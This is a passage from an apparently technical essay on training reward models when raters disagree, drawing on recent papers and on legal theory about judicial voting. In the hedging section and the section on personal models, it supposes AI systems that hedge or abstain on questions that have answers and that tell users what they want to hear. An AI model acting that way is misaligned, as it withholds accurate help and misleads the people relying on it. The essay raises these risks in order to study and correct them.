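Suppose 100 lawyers judge two pairs of answers and can call a tie. On the first pair, 45 choose A, 5 choose B and 50 call a tie. On the second, 70 choose A, 30 choose B and none call a tie. Without the tie option, both votes would be 70–30 if the undecided lawyers split evenly. With it, the first pair gives d = 1.37 and t = 1.57, and the second gives d = 0.85 and t = 0. A reward model could learn from such data that half the lawyers see no difference in the first pair, while in the second they all see one but disagree about which answer is better. It would have to predict the threshold t separately for each pair instead of using one value for the whole dataset.

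A tie can still mean several things. A lawyer might press the tie button because the replies are equally good, because the law is unsettled, or because the prompt leaves out a fact that matters. Separate buttons for these would be useful, at least for experts.

Developers often discard pairs that raters call a tie because many training methods need a winner. But these pairs can teach a reward model to score two answers equally, which it may not learn from pairs with clear winners. A developer can include a tie by giving it a soft label of 0.5.

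### A mean and a variance

A reward model can also give each answer two numbers, one for how much people like it on average and one for how much they differ. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the value of an answer varies along a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. Then

P(A preferred) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

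where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. The denominator is the combined standard deviation.

Votes alone cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation, no matter how many are collected. If the gap between the means is 1 and the combined standard deviation is 2, then 69 percent of raters prefer A, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If the gap is 2 and the combined standard deviation is 4, the share is still 69 percent. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves every predicted vote unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every mean.

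The difference matters when the developer trains an AI system, because the odds of A over B after training depend on e^(d/β), so doubling the gap squares that factor. Votes on a single pair also don't show which answer divides people, because only the combined standard deviation affects the vote. Everyone may find B acceptable while A divides people, or the reverse. Votes on many overlapping pairs could help to settle this, but preference datasets often have only two answers per prompt.

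Fang and colleagues add information about each answer on its own. They ask whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a higher one, which they call anchors. Place the bars at 0 and 1, and suppose that 84 percent of raters put an answer above the low bar and 50 percent put it above the high one. Half the curve lies above 1, so the mean is 1. The low bar must be one standard deviation below the mean, because 84 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the standard deviation is also 1. If only 69 percent had put the answer above the low bar, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the numbers for which Φ gives the two shares,

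s = (distance between the bars) / (z₁ − z₂).

The experiments used Llama models of three sizes and parts of MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, each with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. With the middle size trained on MultiPref, the three anchored versions chose the right answer on 78 to 82 percent of RewardBench items, compared with 72 percent for Bradley-Terry with soft labels, 76 percent for Bradley-Terry with hard labels, and 73 percent for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. Results were less clear on PPE-Preference, a test based on human preferences, where Bradley-Terry with soft labels got 59.3 percent and two of the anchored versions got 56.3 and 58.2. After training on PersonalLLM, all three anchored versions did slightly better than the alternatives on PPE-Preference.

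These gains may not come from measuring disagreement. In these experiments, an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model, rather than people, scored each answer, and the researchers turned the scores into anchor labels of "above" or "below". So the anchored versions learned from a strong outside judge, while the models they were compared with did not. One judge's scores also can't show how far people differ about an answer. The estimated variance might partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict from the text. Asking several human raters whether each answer clears the two bars would be a better test of the idea.

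Bell curves also fit some disagreements badly. In the two-schools world, lawyers either accept answer A or reject it, and few are in the middle. The formula also treats the values of A and B as independent, though a lawyer who accepts A will nearly always reject B.

### A probability for each score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a reward model that gives a probability to each whole score from 1 to 9, instead of assuming a bell curve. These probabilities are taken from those that a language model assigns to the digits. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A has a 70 percent chance of a 9 and a 30 percent chance of a 1, and B is certain to get a 5, A wins 70 percent of the time. A distribution with two peaks, like A's, can represent two schools of thought among raters.

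Votes still don't show which answer's scores have two peaks. If A is certain to get a 5, and B has a 30 percent chance of a 9 and a 70 percent chance of a 1, A again wins 70 percent of the time. The paper partly addresses this by labeling answers "bad" (scores of 1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9), which shifts an answer's probability toward the range for its label. These labels work much like Fang and colleagues' two bars.

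The researchers trained Qwen models of four sizes on about 130,000 samples. The best version averaged 74.2 percent over four tests, compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-4o, the strongest earlier model in their comparison. The quality labels hardly changed the average but made the model's confidence more accurate. On RewardBench, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

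The paper says that its method can capture disagreement among annotators. The distribution can do so in principle, but these results test accuracy and confidence, not whether a wide distribution corresponds to a split vote. The paper also describes the spread as a measure of the model's own uncertainty, which is different from disagreement among annotators. A reward model's predictions may be uncertain for a rare disease on which every doctor agrees, or it may confidently predict that doctors are divided over when to warn patients about unlikely causes.

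The researchers ranked answers by their average score, weighting each of the nine possible scores by its predicted probability. Using the most likely score instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points, mainly because too many answers tied. But the average discards the spread, so an answer that always gets a 5 ranks the same as one that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9.

### From a spread to a reply

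An AI system has to say something to the farmer who asks about the emoji, even if its reward model predicts that lawyers will disagree. Imagine a third reply, C, which explains the Saskatchewan ruling, mentions the dissent and says that courts elsewhere may decide differently. Suppose the two schools would score the replies as follows:

| Reply | First school (70%) | Second school (30%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
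|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the emoji is a signature | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| B: it is not | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| C: the point is disputed | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |

If training maximizes the mean, the system will learn to give A, and the farmer won't be told that the raters disagreed, even if the reward model predicted the disagreement perfectly.

Training can instead reduce the reward for variance. Fang and colleagues use a low point on the bell curve as the reward, such as the value that an answer exceeds 75 percent of the time, which is the mean minus 0.67 standard deviations. That gives 4.7 for A, 1.9 for B and 6.0 for C, so C gets the highest reward. In their experiments, they used the reward model to pick the best of several replies to each of 500 prompts, and lower points on the curve led to better choices. They measured the quality of the replies with another reward model, UltraRM-13b,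 which gives each reply a single score, so the result doesn't show that people who disagree with each other would be happier with the choices.

The system can learn to present both views only if it sometimes writes a reply like C and the reward model gives it a high score. Raters who have compared only A with B provide little evidence about C. Developers should therefore show raters replies like C and ask them to check whether each one describes the disagreement correctly.

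In other cases, asking a question would be more useful than carefully presenting both views. If doctors disagree about the tired user only because they imagine different people, one question about age and weight could remove most of the spread.

The size of a spread doesn't show which of these replies is best. If raters misread a fact, the system should give the correct answer. If they have different tastes, it could follow the user's taste or use a reward model for the relevant group. The developer needs a record of why raters disagreed, such as the reasons they gave or the kind of tie they reported.

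### Training a legal reward model to prefer abstention

A system can also decline to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to identify when a system should decline. They paired each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with ten passages from a legal manual. These passages either included the one that supports the answer or left it out. Four AI models then answered the questions from the passages.

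If the supporting passage was there, Franzone and colleagues ranked an attempted answer above an abstention. They ranked two attempts by faithfulness to the passages, then by correctness, then by completeness. If the passage was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt, even a correct one. These rules produced 3,600 comparisons, and they discarded 2,380 of them as ties.

Before training, one of the models, Ministral-8B, chose the preferred reply 59.3 percent of the time. Training on the legal pairs raised this to only 61.9 percent. One problem was that abstentions are usually much shorter than answers. After the researchers rewrote replies to make their lengths more similar and added pairs from other subjects, the figure rose to 84.9 percent.

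Training also helped with yes-or-no questions about US housing law. Before training, the model answered "Yes" almost every time, so it got only 0.3 percent of the questions whose correct answer was "No" right. After training, it got 74.2 percent of those right, but its accuracy on "Yes" questions fell from 100 to 60.7 percent. On US bar exam questions, it improved by only about four points, well within the margin of error.

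An AI model labeled the replies, and the researchers say that legal experts still need to check a sample. They tested whether the reward models rank replies correctly, not whether a system trained with them gives better legal advice. The abstentions also concern missing evidence rather than open questions of law, since each question had an answer in the manual that the system didn't have access to. In the farmer's case, however, a system could have every relevant ruling, and those rulings could still leave the matter unsettled. Saying "the provided context is insufficient" would then be less helpful than explaining what courts have decided and what remains in doubt.

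### Hedging on questions that have answers

Somebody who agrees with Dworkin could object that this teaches AI systems to hedge. Even in the error world, a reward model trained to predict votes will predict a split, and a penalty for variance will favor C. The farmer then hears that the point is disputed, when some lawyers have simply misread the facts. In medicine, a system could learn that nobody objects to "ask your doctor" and say it even when a user needs to go to a hospital immediately.

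This is a serious objection to penalizing variance on every question. It is a weaker objection to predicting a spread, because a developer can predict that raters will split without rewarding vague answers. Franzone and colleagues' rules penalize an abstention whenever the passages support an answer, so the same reward model can learn to prefer answers in some situations and abstentions in others.

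A developer can also set the price of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A system that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75 percent. This scoring works for questions about drug doses and filing deadlines, where somebody can check the answer. It can't be applied directly to an open question, because there is no correct answer.

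A hedge can also be wrong. A lawyer can check the claim "Courts disagree about this," and if every court has ruled the same way, a rater judging legal accuracy should mark it as an error, however reasonable it sounds. Scoring hedges like any other factual claim would remove much of the incentive to use them as a safe default.

Developers can also correct for a known error rate before they model the spread. If the lawyers get 5 percent of verifiable pairs wrong, the correction raises the emoji vote for A from 70 to about 72 percent and the score gap from 0.85 to 0.96, so most of the split would remain. This assumes that the lawyers make errors as rarely on disputed questions as on verifiable ones. If they make them much more often, the reward model will still treat some errors as disagreement.

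Training on one inferred answer has the opposite risk. A system trained on Dawid-Skene labels may state one school's view of an open question as settled law. To find out which mistake a system makes more often, a developer could ask it questions with known answers and questions that experts have independently judged to be open, and count how often it hedges on each kind.

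## Choosing the panel and counting its votes

A reward model can learn only from the raters a developer recruits, so the developer has to decide who sits on the panel and what a majority vote is supposed to establish.

Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, separate votes that express preferences from votes that express judgments. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong and each has a reason to reconsider. When a parent lets three children vote between a film and miniature golf, the majority can't be wrong, because the parent wants to know what they prefer. When the organizers of a horse race ask three stewards whether one jockey cut off another, the majority can be wrong, because the organizers want to know what happened.

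A small group can also stand in for a larger one. Film producers who test two endings on a few audiences care about those audiences only as a sample of the public. They could ask viewers which ending they prefer, or which one they think the public would prefer. A developer who asks doctors what patients would like uses the second approach.

### Five raters and one right answer

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be more accurate than any of its members. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two answers when voters are equally competent, vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that at least three of them are right is

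10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five raters are right. A panel of three would be right 78 percent of the time, and larger panels would be right more often. But if each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time.

The 84 percent is an average over all the votes the panel might cast. Once the votes are in, the margin matters. If both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favor by 7/3, and each vote for B divides them by 7/3:

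| Vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% |
| 4–1 | 93% |
| 3–2 | 70% |

Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, doubts that expertise can justify the US Supreme Court's practice of deciding cases by a bare majority. He asks whether tossing a coin would be any worse when five experts say yes and four say no. The arithmetic partly supports him. If nine judges each have an independent 70 percent chance of being right, a 5–4 majority is also right 70 percent of the time, which is better than a coin but no better than one judge. The 7–3 vote on the emoji pair would be much stronger evidence. If the question has a right answer and each lawyer had an independent 70 percent chance of finding it, the majority has a 97 percent chance of being right.

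### Raters who learned the same mistake

Shared training can remove most of this advantage. Suppose five doctors went to the same medical school. On three quarters of questions, what they learned is a good guide, and each is right 90 percent of the time. On the other quarter, it is out of date, and each is right only 10 percent of the time. Each doctor is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but a majority of the five is right only 75 percent of the time, rather than 84 percent. Adding a hundred more doctors from the same school would not help, because nearly all of them would be wrong about the same quarter of questions.

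If the doctors had trained at five different schools with unrelated blind spots, the figure would return to 84 percent. So a developer who cares about accuracy but not representation still has a reason to recruit raters with different backgrounds.

Waldron argues that the theorem can still hold when voters discuss a question before voting, because it depends on how competent they are after the discussion. This seems too hasty, because a persuasive but mistaken argument can mislead a whole panel at once, just as an outdated textbook can. Kornhauser and Sager favor discussion because they think judges are more likely to suffer from missing a good argument than from hearing a bad one. They call this a reasonable assumption and do not claim to have shown it.

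Raters also differ in ability. Kornhauser and Sager report a theorem that a small group's majority is more likely to be right than its most competent member if ability follows a particular bell curve. The result can fail with other distributions. If one doctor is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, their majority is right only 79 percent of the time. The developer would do better to follow the best doctor alone, or to give that doctor's vote more weight.

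A majority's members may also disagree about why their answer is right. Suppose one lawyer thinks the thumbs-up is a signature because it came from the owner's phone, and another thinks so because the parties had made earlier deals by text. Each rejects the other's reason, and a third lawyer rejects both. A wins the vote 2–1, but each reason loses 2–1. *Fractured Majorities and Their Reasons* argues that, because of such disagreements, a single decision-maker can be more reliable than a 2–1 majority. It recommends that judges say whether they accept one another's reasoning. Raters could do the same by marking which of their colleagues' reasons they reject.

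A simple majority gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is not always sensible. Nebraska's constitution, for example, requires five of the state's seven supreme court judges to agree before the court can strike down a law. A developer could require four of five raters to approve an answer as safe. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, the panel would approve a dangerous answer 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent under majority rule. But it would also reject 47 percent of the safe answers. Whether the stricter rule is better depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous answer than to withhold a safe one.

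### What a colleague's vote should change

A rater who learns that a colleague chose the other answer has to decide how much weight to give that choice. *The Votes of Other Judges* (Posner and Vermeule, 2016) describes two ways judges can vote. A judge can consider only the legal materials and the arguments, as if alone on the court, like Dworkin's Hercules. Or a judge can also treat the other judges' votes as information about the right answer.

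In *Arguing with Friends*, Baude and Doerfler (2018) think a judge should give significant weight only to the votes of judges who share the same basic method, whom they call "friends". They object to Posner and Vermeule's proposal to give presumptive weight to every other judge's vote. If two judges both follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and still disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, whereas disagreement is "old news" between a judge who follows the words and one who follows the legislators' purpose.

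Suppose a contract lawyer is 70 percent confident that the emoji is a signature, and a colleague votes the other way. How far the lawyer's confidence should fall depends on how predictable that vote was:

| The colleague | The lawyer's new confidence |
|---|---|
| Uses the same method, and is independently right 70 percent of the time | 50% |
| Belongs to the other school, and votes "no" 90 percent of the time when "no" is right and 60 percent when it is wrong | 61% |
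| Belongs to the other school, and always votes "no" | 70% |

The last row supports Baude and Doerfler, because a vote that was certain in advance carries no information. But real judges are probably closer to the middle row. *Vermeule replies to Baude* points out that judges who care about purpose also read the text closely, and that many who care about text will look at a law's history. The two camps use much of the same evidence, so a vote from the other camp can still reveal something about that evidence.

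Houghton (2025) raises a different objection in *Resolving Peer Disagreement about the Law*. If two competent lawyers disagree about which method is right, neither can dismiss the other by saying "your method is wrong", because that is what they disagree about. He concludes that lawyers should always revise their beliefs when they have shared all their arguments and still disagree with their peers. If the two sides are roughly equal, which for him includes a 5–4 split, they should suspend belief about what the law is.

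Much of this dispute is about when to count a disagreement. The lawyer may well learn nothing new from the other school's next vote, but the existence of a rival school of competent lawyers is a reason for doubt. The lawyer's 70 percent should already reflect that doubt, and if it doesn't, the lawyer has not yet counted the disagreement.

Houghton does not treat an even split as evidence that the law has no answer, because he wants a view that every major theory of law could accept. But that reason doesn't show that the split isn't evidence. An even split might be weak evidence that a question is open, particularly if further argument never changes anyone's mind.

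It would still be a mistake to show raters one another's votes before they cast their own. Suppose five raters would split 3–2, but the two in the minority see the other votes and defer, so the recorded vote is 5–0. A developer who treats those votes as independent will be 99 percent confident in the answer when the evidence supports only 70 percent. It is better to collect the votes privately and let the developer revise their confidence in the answer after seeing all of them.

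### A majority without a right answer

If a question has no right answer, a majority vote can't find one, but it may still be a fair way to choose. Waldron considers three defenses of majority decision. The first is that it is efficient, though a coin toss would be quicker. The second is that it may find the truth, which doesn't apply to a question with no right answer. The third is that it is fair. Between two options, majority decision is the only method that always produces a result except in a tie, favors neither option, gives each vote as much positive weight as possible, and counts all votes equally.

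He thinks this works well for citizens, who are entitled to an equal say in how they are governed, but much less well for judges, because nobody has a basic right to an equal vote on the Supreme Court. The best argument he can find for equal votes there is that giving one justice less weight would slight the voters who elected the president who appointed that justice. Raters lack even this indirect connection to the public. Unless a developer has recruited them as representatives, as Coyne's authority model requires, being fair to the ten lawyers is no reason for the farmer to accept their vote.

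A majority decision is also easier to accept if people who lose one vote may win the next. In the two-schools world, the three lawyers in the minority lose on every signature question, and the trained system repeats that result for every user who asks one.

Waldron mentions a proposal for a lottery in which everyone votes and the organizers draw one vote at random to decide. An AI system that reproduces the lawyers' 70–30 split works in much the same way, since three farmers in ten would get answer B. This might be reasonable for jokes or poems, but it is hard to defend for legal advice, because two farmers with identical contracts could get opposite answers and neither would learn that the point was disputed.

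### The voting rule inside the reward model

Training a reward model applies a voting rule even when its developers haven't chosen one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as who the raters are or what instructions they had. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average.

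Suppose 100 lawyers compare three replies to the farmer. A says the emoji is a signature, B says it is not, and C says the point is disputed. Sixty rank them A, C, B. The other forty rank them C, B, A, because they doubt that an emoji can be a signature but think a flat "no" goes too far.

| Reply | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
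| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 0 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 100 | – | 70 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but C has the highest Borda count. If every pair appears equally often in the training data, the reward model will score C about 0.31 points above A. If it were trained only on votes between A and C, it would score A 0.41 points above C. With the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), the 0.31-point gap makes a system that started out equally likely to give either reply about 21 times as likely to give C as A.

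C may well be the better reply for the farmer, and nobody ranks it last. But C wins only because the data include B, which no lawyer ranks first. Without B, the reward model would score A above C. A developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which losing replies to include.

Raters can also change the winner. If 21 of the 60 lawyers who favor A pretend to prefer B to C, the average for C falls to 59.5 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport. Few raters would know enough about the other votes to do this, but an organized group might.

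The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a score that can take any value for each answer. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the Borda count and the majority always agree. But a reward model also learns from similar answers to other prompts, so comparisons with a third type of answer could still affect the result. How often this reverses a majority in real preference data is unclear.

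Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning it wastes the time of 80 students, who each lose 1 point of benefit, and gives each of the other 20 students 20 points. Mentioning the grant has a net benefit of 320 points, but the students would vote 80–20 against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also caution that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

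They studied a related problem in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together. Then they used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a system into giving harmful replies, to check how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
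|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the votes produced a compromise that nobody had chosen. The researchers then trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, a predecessor of the mean-and-variance models described above. When they ranked replies by a very low point in that range, the model scored the harmful reply higher only 13.4 percent of the time, and its agreement about helpfulness was 66.2 percent. A developer who has recorded which instructions each rater followed can take the more direct approach of training separate models and deciding openly how to combine them.

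### Letting the developer choose the rule

Several methods replace this hidden voting rule with one the developer chooses. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer then specifies a panel, for example five lawyers from each school, and the program combines the predicted judgments of raters who fit the description.

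The choice of panel can determine which reply scores highest. In the earlier example, lawyers of the first school score the replies 9 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C, and lawyers of the second score them 2, 9 and 6. On a panel of ten, A has the highest average if six or more members come from the first school. B wins if four or fewer do, and C wins only if the panel is evenly split. This is a panel composition effect like those in the appeals courts, except that the developer creates it on purpose. That at least makes the choice visible, so other people can object to it.

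The main alternatives would treat the farmer differently:

| Method | What the developer has to know | Reply to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| One model, average score | Scores from a representative set of raters | A |
| Jury learning | Enough about each rater to predict their votes | A, B or C, depending on the panel |
| A separate model for each school | Each rater's school, and which school to use for this user | A or B |
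| Protecting the worst-served group | Each rater's school | C |
| A personal model | The farmer's own past choices | Whichever reply the farmer tends to like |

Separate models work best where users belong to the same groups as the raters. A reader who likes short answers can have a model trained by people who also like them. But the farmer doesn't belong to any school of thought on contract law, and wants to know what a court will decide. Like NUTMEG, separate models also require developers to know which raters belong together.

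Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 method, MaxMin-RLHF, that trains for the worst-served group instead of the average person. In the example, this method would favor C, which gives both schools a 6, because A and B each leave one school with a 2. The variance penalty Fang and colleagues used in 2026 can have a similar effect without group labels.

However, protecting the worst-served group gives a small group a lot of power. Suppose 2 percent of raters oppose a proven vaccine. They score a reply recommending it 1 and a reply advising against it 5, while everyone else scores the replies 9 and 2. The lowest score is 1 for the recommendation and 2 for the warning, so the system would learn to advise against the vaccine.

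A personal model avoids imposing one group's taste on another, but it can learn to produce the answers people want to hear. The farmer presumably doesn't want to owe $82,200.21, and if he likes replies that take his side, a model trained on his choices might answer that the emoji was not a signature. Personal models are therefore safer for tone, length and layout than for the legal conclusion.

### Whether to keep every view

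Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement among raters as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values. On this view, a developer should keep the three lawyers' votes even if a reward model trained without them would score higher on every test. Xu and colleagues describe how researchers first treated disagreement as noise to remove and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance.

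They recommend that developers recruit raters as a survey company would, by defining the population and setting quotas for groups within it, and that they publish each rater's votes. They accept that this costs more. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissents.

This argument works well for preferences, because people who like different writing styles aren't making a mistake that a developer should correct. It is much weaker for judgments about facts. If one person calculates that 121 × 11 is 1,321 and another gets 1,331, there is no reason to train a system to respect both results. Xu and colleagues do exclude errors, which they define as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. But a doctor can understand the instructions, work carefully, and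 still be wrong because the treatment they apply is outdated.

Coyne allows developers to give priority to experts, and perhaps to exclude everyone else, when raters supply evidence about a difficult question. Safety can justify a similar limit. Most of a panel may like a reply that explains how to make a weapon, but the people the weapon might harm did not get to vote on it.

Developers can exclude a view from training without deleting it from the record. A judge's dissenting opinion doesn't bind anyone, but later judges can read it and may decide that it was right. A developer could likewise keep the vote for the outdated treatment, mark it as wrong and give it no weight in the reward model. The vote would then still be on record if a new clinical trial vindicated the treatment.

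A majority may call its opponents incompetent simply because they disagree. Houghton's rule against using a disputed point to dismiss the other side helps prevent this. It would be circular to remove the three contract lawyers because they keep getting signature questions wrong, when the dispute is about what counts as a signature. The developer could avoid this circularity when removing a doctor who often gets drug doses wrong by relying on questions it can check.
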